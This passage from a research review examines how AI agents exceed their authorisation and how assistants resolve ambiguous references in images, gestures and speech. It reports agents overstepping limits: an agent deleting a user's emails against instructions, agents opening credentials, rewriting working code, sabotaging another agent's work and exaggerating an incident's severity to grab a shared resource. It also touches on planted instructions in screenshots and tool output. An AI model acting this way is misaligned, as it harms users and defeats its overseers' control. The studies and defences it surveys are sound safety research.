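Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, uses P for the actions the system permits and D for the actions assigned to the agent. An action that changes something is a violation if it is in P but not in D. In the table, archiving, deleting and sending are all in P but not in D.

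The gap exists even when permissions are configured correctly, because organisations grant permissions by role and seldom change them, but assign work task by task. Similarly, a person may connect an assistant to their mailbox once and then ask it for something different every day.

Kanchi's definition doesn't cover an agent that reads something private without changing anything. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does count unauthorised reading, but only from places listed in advance as sensitive, such as the folder that holds a user's access keys.

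### The agent that was told to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). Yue said she then watched it "speedrun deleting" her emails (Fortune, 2026). It deleted more than 200. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

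According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost the instruction during context compaction. The database lists the deletions only as attempted, so the accounts differ on how much the agent did. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but thought she might have missed one. Compaction is a plausible cause, because when Wang and colleagues tested an almost identical instruction, their agent deleted emails without approval only after compaction.

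The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but if that inbox was too small to fill the context, the trial could not have revealed this problem. The task Yue set required only reading. With read-only access, the agent could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

### Whose words can grant permission

An agent receives instructions, emails and web pages as one long text, so developers train models to rank the sources. OpenAI published such a ranking in 2024 and called it the instruction hierarchy. It puts the operator (the company that builds a product on the model) first, the user second and text returned by a tool last. Brown (2026), in *Your Agent Trusts a Stale CLAUDE.md Over Your Code*, explains that the ranking is meant to stop a web page or file from taking over the agent.

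The operator and the user each set limits on what an agent may do, and its actions should stay within both. If a booking service caps deposits at $100, its users can't authorise more. If a user only asks whether a table is free, the operator's permission to take deposits doesn't authorise the agent to take one. A restaurant's web page can't widen either limit. If the agent reads there that every booking needs a deposit, it should report this to the user rather than treat it as a reason to pay. But a user can authorise the agent to follow instructions in a text, for example by saying "do everything on this checklist".

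A source's rank determines which instructions take priority, but not whether they are still current. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small software projects, each with a file of instructions for coding agents. The file specified one convention and the existing code used another, as happens when a team changes its practice and forgets to update the file. They then had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI add a feature to each project.

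The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing, working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, although the user had asked only for a new feature. The project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the ranking, because the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. The results would look much the same if agents preferred a written rule to an example of practice. Whatever the cause, adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file to give the existing code precedence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent and stopped the rewrites.

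### How often agents go beyond the request

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks. Each task has an "authorization contract" containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions outside the authorisation. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum, but posting there from the user's account is outside the authorisation.

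The tools allow the listed actions, so only the agent's judgement stops it from taking them. Every task can be completed without these actions. A language model reads the record of each run and decides separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it took any listed action.

The researchers ran four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, the programs that carry out a model's tool calls and manage its context. Agents went out of scope in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness.

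Agents went out of scope about as often in the runs they completed (19.1 per cent) as in those they didn't. GLM 5.3 completed about 95 per cent of its tasks and also went out of scope most often. More reasoning made no significant difference overall, with a rate of 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high. For individual combinations, the change ranged from a drop of 5.9 points to a rise of 5.6, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

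The agents also weren't clearly more careful when more was at stake. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they took the listed action 17.9 per cent of the time when it would do direct harm and 20.8 per cent when it wouldn't, a difference that was not significant. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient rule (23.5 per cent), than when they faced planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent).

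*SNARE* (2026) reports a similar figure for coding agents, which took unauthorised actions on 19.51 per cent of harmless tasks. In one task, agents asked to migrate a database opened a file of production credentials. The similarity between the two figures is probably a coincidence. Researchers designed both sets of tasks to tempt agents into overstepping, so neither figure estimates how often agents do so in everyday use.

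### Whether users would agree with the labels

A person who labelled 100 AuthorizationBench runs agreed with the automatic judge on 97 of them about whether the agent had gone out of scope. This is reassuring, but it mainly tests whether a listed action took place. Two people also reviewed 35 of the 286 tasks, mostly for plausibility and consistency with the original case. Neither check provides much evidence about whether a user would have put the action on the list.

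The labels are most convincing for the 44 original cases, where the source supports the claim that the agent overstepped. The other 242 tasks are variations that language models wrote. A language model also plays the user, with instructions to refuse everything on the list. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that real users may change their minds, negotiate or give inconsistent instructions. Their metric misses any overstepping that isn't on the list, so the true rate for these tasks could be higher than the measured rate.

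The person and the automatic judge disagreed on one case in which a performer asks the AI agent to send their show dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sends the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The person considered the additions out of scope and the judge did not. Many performers would probably be glad to have the venue included, but some would not want the ticket tier shared.

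*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence of what people would say. In the experiment, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including emails, an airport trip and the tidying up afterwards. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and Yan classed the other seven as overreach. One group approved or refused every action as it came up. Another first wrote general rules, and the agent asked them only when their rules required it.

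| Action beyond the task | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people with rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 61% |
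| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Even the first group approved 40 per cent of the actions Yan had labelled overreach. Hardly anyone objected to the call to the airport. The group split on most of the other actions, with about a third in favour, so no outside label could match what everyone wanted. The limits of a request are largely private intent, as defined earlier.

This doesn't make the labels wrong, because approving an action when asked creates an authorisation that didn't exist before. An agent that bought the lounge pass without asking would have exceeded its instructions even for participants who would have said yes, because it couldn't have known who they were. The participants were also spending imaginary money. The 19.2 per cent is therefore better read as the rate at which agents took a listed action without permission than as the rate at which users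 would have minded.

In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before finishing went out of scope in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that did not. This is only a correlation, and the simulated user never approved a listed action. Real users might approve many of these actions, so asking would make them authorised without preventing them.

### Rules written in advance

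The people who wrote rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. In a third group, a language model reviewed the actions first, allowed eight and passed the other ten to the user.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
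| Requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Actions beyond the task blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Writing rules gave the weakest protection. The difference from approving every action remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the model's review did not. Writing rules took less time than approving every action, but this difference could be due to chance. Rules written once should save more time over a longer period.

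The immediate reason is that the rules decided very few cases in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. In this group, 148 actions beyond the task went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them on the spot, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15. A "never" rule on private information would have blocked two unwanted actions and nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That was reasonable, because they couldn't know in advance which cases would come up.

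It is harder to explain why people with rules were so lenient when asked. Those who chose "never" for a category got no requests about it, so the people who did answer were more permissive. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even including the actions that rules decided, 60 per cent of actions beyond the task went ahead in this group, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked to approve every action. Nineteen of the 35 participants joined after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them.

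Yan did not test why this happened, but writing a rule may make people feel that they have already taken precautions. Similarly, participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment checked answers less critically after the assistant had asked them questions.

The problem was different in the group with the model reviewer. The model sent the user all seven actions that went beyond the task, but people approved 46 per cent of them. Better detection could not have improved that result, because the model missed none in this small set.

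### Limits stated in the request

Users can also state a task's limits when they request it. Qu and colleagues tested this with 76 coding scenarios. In a typical one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some obvious rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live service. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that one stated what the user consented to. The table shows how often Claude Code went out of scope with three models.

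| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The researchers chose these scenarios by hand and regard the differences as an upper limit. When they also varied other features at random, such as prompt style and the number of distracting files, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 points. MiniMax's 21.1 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent in a second batch of runs. Stating the scope seems to help, but the gain may be only a few percentage points across more varied requests.

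The experiment shows why a test of whether agents can work out limits for themselves has to leave those limits unstated. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 would have got a perfect score on a test that spelled them out, which would have measured only whether it could follow them.

In a larger set of 500 scenarios, the harness made more difference than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code and 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. On average across the models, OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. AuthorizationBench shows no such advantage, with rates between 18.1 and 19.7 per cent for all three harnesses, including OpenHands. The benefit may therefore depend on the kind of task or on the harness's settings.

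An agent can do more than expected without overstepping. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful coding runs, removing each piece of the agent's changes in turn and rerunning the tests to see whether it was needed. Agents changed more lines than human developers did, but in the larger of two benchmarks most of the extra lines were tests and documentation. About 11 per cent of the agents' code in that benchmark was unnecessary, compared with about 14 per cent of the developers'. Rerunning the tests can't determine whether the user wanted the extra documentation.

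### Limits enforced by the system

Kanchi studied what makes agents act outside their assignment and whether a technical barrier prevents the damage. Two agents each prepare a software release on shared machines. Either can cancel or restart the other's work, though a written record assigns each its own release. In some runs, an agent's reward depends only on its own result. In others, it depends on how far the agent is ahead of the other, so ruining the other release increases its reward. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

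| Option to interfere | Reward | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available but not listed | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed | own result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed | relative | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed with its payoff | own result | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed with its payoff | relative | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same tools and permissions throughout. The runs differed in whether the agents' list of possible actions included interfering, what the agents would gain from it, and how they were rewarded. An agent may take a listed action as a hint about what it is supposed to do, even when its written assignment rules that action out. A builder can therefore reduce the risk by listing only the actions the task needs, but this is no guarantee. In a smaller test in another setting, GLM-5 interfered in one run out of ten when the option was not listed.

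Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs. When they explained why, they mostly mentioned harm or unfairness to the other agent, and much less often that the work wasn't theirs. A model that reasons this way might still overstep where no one would be hurt, and such cases made up over a third of the violations in AuthorizationBench.

To test enforcement, the two agents were given security incidents with deadlines that both could meet, and a simple program refused any action on the other agent's incident. Interference fell from 27 runs in 40 to none for Sonnet 4.5 and from 24 to none for DeepSeek, as the program guaranteed. More usefully, the other agent's missed deadlines fell from 15 and 14 to zero. Both agents finished their work in all 40 runs, up from 16 and 21, so the program prevented no useful work in this setting.

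The program added no model calls. Having a smaller model judge each action also blocked all interference, but it added 10 to 30 calls per run, each typically taking 0.8 seconds.

The barriers didn't prevent all harm. An agent could exaggerate the severity of its own incident to claim a resource that both agents needed. Neither barrier blocked this, because the agent was acting on its own work, and barriers of this kind restrict what an agent can act on without checking whether it is honest. In one run, the exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline.

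The program also had an exact record of who owned what. A user who says "delete the newsletters I never read" provides no such record, and turning that request into a rule requires the interpretation that the barrier was supposed to avoid.

### What each kind of limit costs

| Where the limit comes from | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent infers it | no effort from the user | the agent guesses a limit that this user doesn't share |
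| The user states it | the user has to foresee the action | the statement is incomplete, out of date or lost in compaction |
| The user approves each action | about eight seconds per action in Yan's simulation | the user approves something they never wanted |
| The system enforces it | someone has to write exact rules, which may block useful exceptions | the agent does harm with an action it is allowed to take |

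As with clarifying questions, the choice depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent attempts the wrong action 4 per cent of the time even when told not to, and that users refuse 60 per cent of wrong actions when asked. If the mistake is to archive an email that takes a minute to find again, asking for approval saves

0.04 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.4 seconds

on average, which isn't worth eight seconds of the user's time. If the mistake is to delete a file that would take ten hours to recreate, asking saves over 14 minutes.

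When a task doesn't need a dangerous action, it is better to remove the permission for it, as with read-only access for an agent that only makes suggestions. When the task does need the action, the system can often make it reversible. If an agent can move emails to a bin but can't empty it, the user can quickly restore anything deleted by mistake, and so can let the agent work without approving every step. Payments and sent messages can't be reversed this way, but a short delay before they go out lets the user cancel them, provided the user is watching.

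## Reading intent from images, pointing and speech

An agent can stay within its authorisation and still act on the wrong object. Suppose a user photographs a kitchen shelf with a blue mug on the left and two white mugs beside it, and writes "Order another mug like this one." The sentence and the photograph are each clear on their own, but together they are ambiguous because "this one" could refer to any of the three mugs.

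The user may have sent a picture because it shows something they couldn't easily describe, such as the curve of a handle. In Peng's terms, a photograph can carry private intent that a typed prompt would have left out. In other requests, the user is asking about something in the picture, such as whether a cracked mug is safe to use. In both cases, the picture usually also shows things the user didn't mean to bring up, like the coffee next to the mug or a letter with someone's address on it.

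### Which object "this one" means

The object that a speaker means by an expression such as "this one" is its referent. Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, define ambiguity by counting the regions of a picture that fit an instruction. If exactly one fits, the instruction is clear, and if several fit, it is ambiguous. (If none fits, the request doesn't match the picture, which calls for a different reply.)

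The assistant's belief over intents therefore has to cover both what the user wants done and which object they mean. Words and gestures are both evidence about this:

new belief ∝ old belief × probability of the words × probability of the gesture

Suppose the user is now standing in front of the shelf. They say "the white one" and point roughly between the blue mug and the white mug in the middle. The numbers are illustrative.

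| Mug | Belief before | Probability of the gesture | Probability of "the white one" | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, left | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| White, middle | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| White, right | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The gesture alone would leave the blue mug and the middle mug tied, and the words alone would leave the two white mugs tied. Together they favour the middle mug by more than four to one.

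The task can also be evidence about which object the user means. If the mug on the right is cracked and the user has asked for a replacement, the assistant should favour that mug from the start. If it initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to the cracked mug and 0.2 to each of the others, the same words and gesture raise the middle mug to only 0.59 and leave the cracked one at 0.39. Whether the assistant should ask which mug the user means then depends on the value of information, which in turn depends on how much trouble the wrong mug would cause.

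The formula treats the words and the gesture as independent once the referent is known. But people who point carefully have less reason to add a description, and someone who adds "the white one" may doubt their gesture was enough.

### How precisely people point

Casual pointing is imprecise. In *IntenBot*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 people in virtual-reality headsets give orders to a robot in a simulated home with 95 objects. GPT-4o received a transcript of each order and a list of the objects near where the person was looking and pointing. It interpreted orders best when the list included everything within 14 degrees of the gaze and 11 degrees of the finger. At a distance of two metres, 11 degrees is nearly 40 centimetres to either side, which could easily include three neighbouring mugs. The researchers later refined the system to prioritise objects within 2.8 degrees of the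 gaze and 8 degrees of the finger, because the wider ranges included too many objects.

People used fewer words when a gesture could supply a detail, but they didn't finish sooner. Half of them said they pointed after speaking. Complete spoken orders were significantly more accurate than orders that relied on a gesture.

The system misinterpreted 26 per cent of the orders, and nearly three quarters of those errors came from transcribing the pronunciation of the participants, none of whom was a native English speaker. After the researchers corrected the transcripts and one fault in the output format, accuracy rose to 95 per cent. This measure was lenient, because an order counted as correct if the right instruction was anywhere among nine suggestions. In the full system, the user waits about 15 seconds and then confirms each order by picking one of these suggestions.

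### Pointing in front of a wearer's camera

Smart glasses see roughly what the wearer sees, including the wearer's own hand. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Plug-and-Play Clarifier*, use geometry to work out where the hand is pointing:

1. The system finds the tip and base of the finger and estimates the depth of everything in the picture.
2. It extends the line of the finger into the scene until the line meets a surface.
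3. It crops the picture to the hand and the area around that point.
4. A model answers the user's question from the cropped picture.

On 500 questions that involved pointing, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 67.4 to 72.6 per cent and GPT-4o's from 65.2 to 69.0. Eight models gained between 3.2 and 6.6 points, but even with the added geometry, the best model got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. The depth estimate is least reliable for thin or reflective objects, where the line can pass through the target.

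The same system checks whether the object is blurred or partly out of view and, if so, tells the user how to move the camera. This instruction works like a clarifying question, which the user answers by doing so. On 500 flawed pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the right guidance 46.2 per cent of the time without the check and 64.6 per cent with it.

Video adds the problem of matching each gesture to the right moment. In an example from *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B answered that two pots were different colours, although the camera wearer had pointed to two black ones. To address this, the researchers give the model the three-dimensional positions of the hand's joints along with the video.

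### Noticing that several objects fit

An assistant has to notice that more than one mug fits a request before it can ask which one the user means. Cecchinato and colleagues tested models' ability to notice such ambiguity on 480 Japanese instructions to a robot, each paired with a picture from the robot's camera and an earlier dialogue. Japanese speakers often leave out the object of a verb, so an instruction can be as short as "Pass". The models first judged, without seeing the dialogue, whether each instruction was ambiguous. Some models then had to locate the object, with and without the dialogue.

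| Source of ambiguity | Example | Qwen3-VL notices | Gemma 3 notices | Qwen3-VL finds the object, with dialogue | Gain from dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects of the same kind | "Pass me the mug" | 32.8% | 39.7% | 62.1% | 6.9 points |
| Several with the same attribute | "Pass me the white object" | 54.5% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 14.5 points |
| Pronoun | "Put it on the table" | 96.7% | 96.7% | 63.9% | 42.6 points |
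| Object left out | "Pass" | 100.0% | 93.1% | 84.5% | 60.3 points |

Both models almost always detected incomplete wording, but usually failed to detect that a picture contained several mugs. A model can identify "Pass" as incomplete without using the picture.

Across all 480 instructions, the dialogue raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy in finding the object from 63.5 to 79.0 per cent. Cecchinato and colleagues conclude that visual ambiguity, where several objects of the same kind are in view, remains the bottleneck because dialogue helps with it least. This fits two older systems, GLIP and MDETR, much better than it fits Qwen3-VL. Even with a summary of the dialogue, they found the right object among several of the same kind only 32.8 and 25.9 per cent of the time, compared with over 52 per cent for pronouns. The conclusion is only partly right for Qwen3-VL, which did about as well on several mugs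 as on pronouns once it had the dialogue. Its gain on several mugs was small partly because it already found the right one more than half the time from the instruction alone, as a guess between two mugs would.

In 58 of the 232 ambiguous cases, the researchers deliberately supplied a dialogue that didn't resolve the ambiguity, so no system could have scored 100 per cent without guessing.

When the researchers replaced the dialogue with neutral acknowledgements of similar length, the benefit disappeared. Shuffling the turns did little harm, though the order would presumably matter more if the user had changed their mind about which object they wanted.

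### Keeping a list of candidates

*Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding* (Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino, 2026) more directly tests a model's belief about which objects the user could mean. Its benchmark, CandVG, has 1,249 dialogues that start with a request such as "Can you pass me the drink?" After each turn, the model has to mark every object that still fits. The F1 score combines the share of marked objects that are correct with the share of correct objects that the model marked, and is 1 for a perfect match. Pairs of human annotators agreed with each other at about 0.94.

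The best models, two versions of GPT-5.6, scored 0.649. Qwen3.5 27B was the best of 18 models at finding the object once only one remained, at 81.9 per cent, but scored 0.441 on sets. The objects it marked were usually right, but it marked too few from the first turn onwards. This resembles the premature answers that Laban and colleagues saw in text conversations. The smaller Qwen3 VL 4B instead kept too many candidates after the user had ruled them out.

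The simplest remedy is to tell the model to identify the kind of object, list every example in the picture and then remove those that the dialogue rules out. With this instruction, three larger models found 4 to 10 percentage points more of the set, but two of three small models, the kind most likely to fit on a pair of glasses, found less of it.

### Asking only when the picture is ambiguous

A model that always asks "Which one?" catches every ambiguous question, but it also annoys users by asking when there is only one mug. In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) try to get three models of about 8 billion parameters to ask for clarification, or to answer for each possible object, only when the question is ambiguous.

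Their method changes the model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers first record this activity for many pictures and questions, pairing each with two replies, one that addresses the ambiguity and one that just picks an object. They average the difference between the two recordings to get a direction. Adding this direction makes the model more likely to ask for clarification or list the possible answers, and subtracting it makes a direct answer more likely. A separate classifier predicts whether a question is ambiguous, and the method adds or subtracts the direction accordingly.

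| Method | Asks or lists when ambiguous | Asks or lists when clear | Handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and steering, always on | 86.4% | 66.3% | 59.0% |
| Instruction and steering, with the classifier | 73.6% | 17.0% | 77.0% |

With an instruction alone steering every reply, the model handled about 62 per cent of questions appropriately, slightly fewer than with no steering. The improvement came from choosing when to steer, which suggests a simpler design where the classifier only decides whether to include the instruction, but the main comparison doesn't test this. The classifier was right 93.8 per cent of the time on one dataset and 77.2 per cent on the other, where its mistakes caused most of the remaining errors.

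A model can list the possible objects and still describe some of them incorrectly. A person checked 50 of each model's replies to ambiguous questions. Depending on the model, 26 to 31 replies covered several objects and described them correctly, while another 9 to 16 covered several but got facts about them wrong.

### Text, picture and sound together

A speaker's tone can change what the words mean. For example, "Great, another mug" can be thanks or a complaint. An assistant that transcribes speech before interpreting it, as IntenBot does, discards the tone.

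*TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 327 questions, each with a text, a picture and a sound clip. The sound might reveal the speaker's tone or identity, or what is happening around them. Five annotators checked that each question has one correct answer when all three sources are available and at least two possible answers with any one source missing. The questions form 86 groups in which a change to the text, picture or sound changes the answer. A system gets credit for a group only if it answers every question in it correctly.

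| | Questions correct | Groups correct |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, choosing from a list | 95.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from a list | 90.4% | 71.2% |
| Humans, no list | 88.4% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no list | 18.4% | 4.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of 14 systems. The results without a list of possible interpretations are closer to ordinary use, because users don't include such a list with their requests.

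The results with a list are harder to trust. Given only the text, Gemini still answered 85.7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 41.8 per cent for humans, and got every question right in 42.6 per cent of the groups. If only the picture or sound changes within a group, a model given only the text gets the same input each time and can't give different correct answers. In many groups, the wording of the questions or options must therefore differ in a way that reveals the answers. The paper's scores by level of ambiguity also don't average to its overall scores. For example, Gemini's scores would average about 94 per cent, but its overall score is listed as 90.4 per cent.

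The comparison still suggests that models use sound less than people do. Without the sound clip, human accuracy fell by 27 points and Gemini's by 7.5. Part of that difference may again come from clues in the text.

### When the request doesn't match the picture

Sometimes nothing in the picture fits the request. In one example from *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user asked for the name of a structure at the base of the skull but attached a geometry diagram. GPT-5.2 confidently named a structure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the mismatch and asked for clarification.

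The benchmark has 3,146 flawed questions. Some have text that contradicts the picture, some hide the relevant part of the picture, and others ask for something that no picture could show. On average, 14 models pointed out the flaw 33.2 per cent of the time. The Qwen3-VL models did best, at 53 to 60 per cent, compared with 40.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31.7 for GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.1 pointed out a flaw, it usually identified the cause correctly. Models that reason before answering sometimes identified the flaw while reasoning but left it out of the reply.

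All the questions are flawed, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect detection score. The ranking therefore doesn't show which model would be most useful to someone whose pictures are mostly fine. The AmbiSteer test avoids this problem by including equal numbers of clear and ambiguous questions.

### Seeing the same picture is not agreement

When a user and an assistant look at the same photograph, the assistant may assume too readily that they mean the same thing by "the white mug". Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, tested this with recorded conversations in which one person describes a route to another whose map is slightly different. In one case, the first person's map has two parked vans and the second person's has one. Both say "the parked van" and seem to agree, but they mean different vans.

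Qwen3-VL-8B had to judge from a conversation whether the two speakers meant the same landmark, which they did in 72.1 per cent of 13,077 cases. Giving it both maps raised its accuracy from 61.4 to 73.7 per cent, barely better than always answering yes. With the maps, it correctly identified more of the cases where the speakers meant the same landmark (82.2 per cent, up from 59.0) but fewer of those where they didn't (51.8 per cent, down from 67.7). A written description of the maps had nearly the same effect, so the cause is the information about the scene, whether it comes as images or text. The model seems to have treated a landmark's presence on the maps as if it were already common ground.

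Models also talk about pictures differently from people. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, used a game in which two players each see three photographs and must work out which ones they share. Over three rounds, pairs of people scored 16.6 out of 18 with 338 words in 74 short turns. Two copies of GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 with 800 words in 15 turns. People checked as they went along and shortened their descriptions once they had agreed on them. GPT-4.1 sometimes scored well by copying its partner's guesses, which worked when both players had the same answers, so a good score doesn't show that the two had understood each other. These models are now old and were playing each other, so the result is weak evidence of how a current assistant would do with a person.

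Most of these conversations concern a fixed set of pictures and a fixed goal. CandVG follows the candidates over several turns, but its users rarely switch to a different object, so it hardly tests whether a model would drop the earlier object after "no, the other one". A new photograph at each turn would add another difficulty, because "the white one" could then refer to something in an earlier picture.

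### Screenshots and generated pictures

A screenshot can contain instructions as well as objects. Suppose a user asks "Can you sort this out?" and attaches a screenshot of a group chat in which a friend has written "Book the place on the corner for eight". The user has made the friend's message part of the request, but not the advertisement in the same screenshot that reads "Renew now". Ranking the user above other sources doesn't separate the message from the advertisement, because both arrive in the user's screenshot. TRIAD and MMPCBench don't test whether a model can make this distinction, although a mistake could lead an agent to act on a stranger's instruction.

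Fidelity also matters when a model produces pictures. If a user asks for a birthday card with their dog on it, the model can draw a good card with the wrong dog. Peng's gap between filling slots and filling them with the right values could well be wider for pictures than for text, though Peng's experiments scored only text. A sentence can mention "a dog" and leave the breed open, but a realistic picture has to show a particular size, coat and colour, so the model fills those slots whether or not it has the right values. The user could supply the missing values by attaching a photograph of the dog, but the model would then have to work out whether the card should also include the collar and the sofa that appear in it.

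## Measuring whether the intent was understood and preserved

Someone who had never seen the user's dog would probably give the birthday card full marks. To notice the mistake, an evaluator has to know what the user wanted, which the picture alone doesn't show. The table lists five ways to test whether an assistant understood a request and carried it out.

| Test | What the evaluator needs | What a good result leaves open |
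|---|---|---|
| Score the output against a list | the user's requirements in writing | whether the list includes everything the user wanted |
| Reword the request | sets of prompts that mean the same thing | whether the answers are right |
| Read the model's internal activity | a model whose workings are open to inspection | whether the model acts on what it has encoded |
| Simulate the user | a program that behaves like a user | whether people would get the same result |
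| Have people use the assistant | time, money and participants | whether the participants noticed every mistake |

### Scoring the output against a list

Peng removed one dimension at a time from complete prompts, partly to find out whether an overall mark detects missing requirements. The 30 tasks covered travel, business analysis and technical documents. Six models answered the complete and reduced prompts in Chinese, and three of them also answered in English and Japanese, for a total of 2,880 outputs. DeepSeek-V3, one of the six models, was the judge. It gave each output an overall mark from 1 to 5, then scored each dimension 0, 0.5 or 1 against the complete prompt. The fidelity score is the weighted total of the dimension scores.

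The judge gave 84.7 per cent of the Chinese outputs the top overall mark, but nearly a third of those had a fidelity score below 0.8 (25.7 per cent of all Chinese outputs). In English, 58.6 per cent of the scored outputs had both the top mark and a fidelity score below 0.8, but that figure covers only three models, so it isn't a fair comparison with the Chinese one. One business analysis got full marks although it used neither of the two methods in the complete prompt.

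Part of this gap comes from the procedure. The judge apparently gave the overall mark before it saw the complete prompt, so it couldn't penalise an output for missing a requirement it hadn't been shown. An evaluator who sees only the user's message is in the same position. But the result doesn't show that a judge given all the requirements from the start would miss as much.

A more serious problem with the fidelity score is that removing a requirement from the prompt barely changed it on average. The score should fall when the model can't guess the missing requirement. Across the 2,520 outputs from reduced prompts, it fell by an average of less than 0.005. It rose by an average of 0.118 in the 795 cases that Peng classes as public and fell by an average of 0.061 in the 1,725 private ones.

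Peng also tested the predictions that removing a dimension would lower structural recovery and that it would lower fidelity. In Chinese, the data supported the first prediction 83 per cent of the time and the second 17 per cent. In English, the figures were 89 per cent and zero. Peng takes this as evidence that models fill the empty slot with generic content. But that should have left structural recovery about the same and lowered fidelity, which is the reverse of these results.

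One possible reason is that a model can earn half marks by assuming a plausible default. By Peng's rule, models coped without the location in travel tasks 85 per cent of the time. But when two of those models were given only the title and subject of each task, they agreed that the location was predictable in only 10 per cent of the tasks.

Two people then rated 60 of the outputs without seeing the judge's scores.

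| Outputs | Number | Judge's average mark | People's average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top overall mark, fidelity below 0.8 | 25 | 5.0 | 3.12 |
| Top overall mark, fidelity 0.9 or above | 15 | 5.0 | 3.90 |
| From complete prompts | 10 | 4.9 | 3.90 |
| Overall mark of 3 or below | 10 | 3.0 | 3.00 |

People gave only 3.90 to the high-fidelity outputs, so more than half of the gap between 5.0 and 3.12 reflects stricter marking in general. The other 0.8 points or so are associated with the missing requirements. That difference is still meaningful, and it puts the low-fidelity outputs close to the ones the judge had marked down.

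The two raters, both research collaborators, agreed on overall marks barely more than chance would predict (0.006, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more on fidelity, and their average fidelity scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the judge's, compared with 0.25 for overall marks. This comparison is skewed against overall marks because the judge gave at least 40 of the 60 outputs a 5, which left little variation to correlate. No outside group has repeated the study, and Peng acknowledges that the theory needs independent replication.

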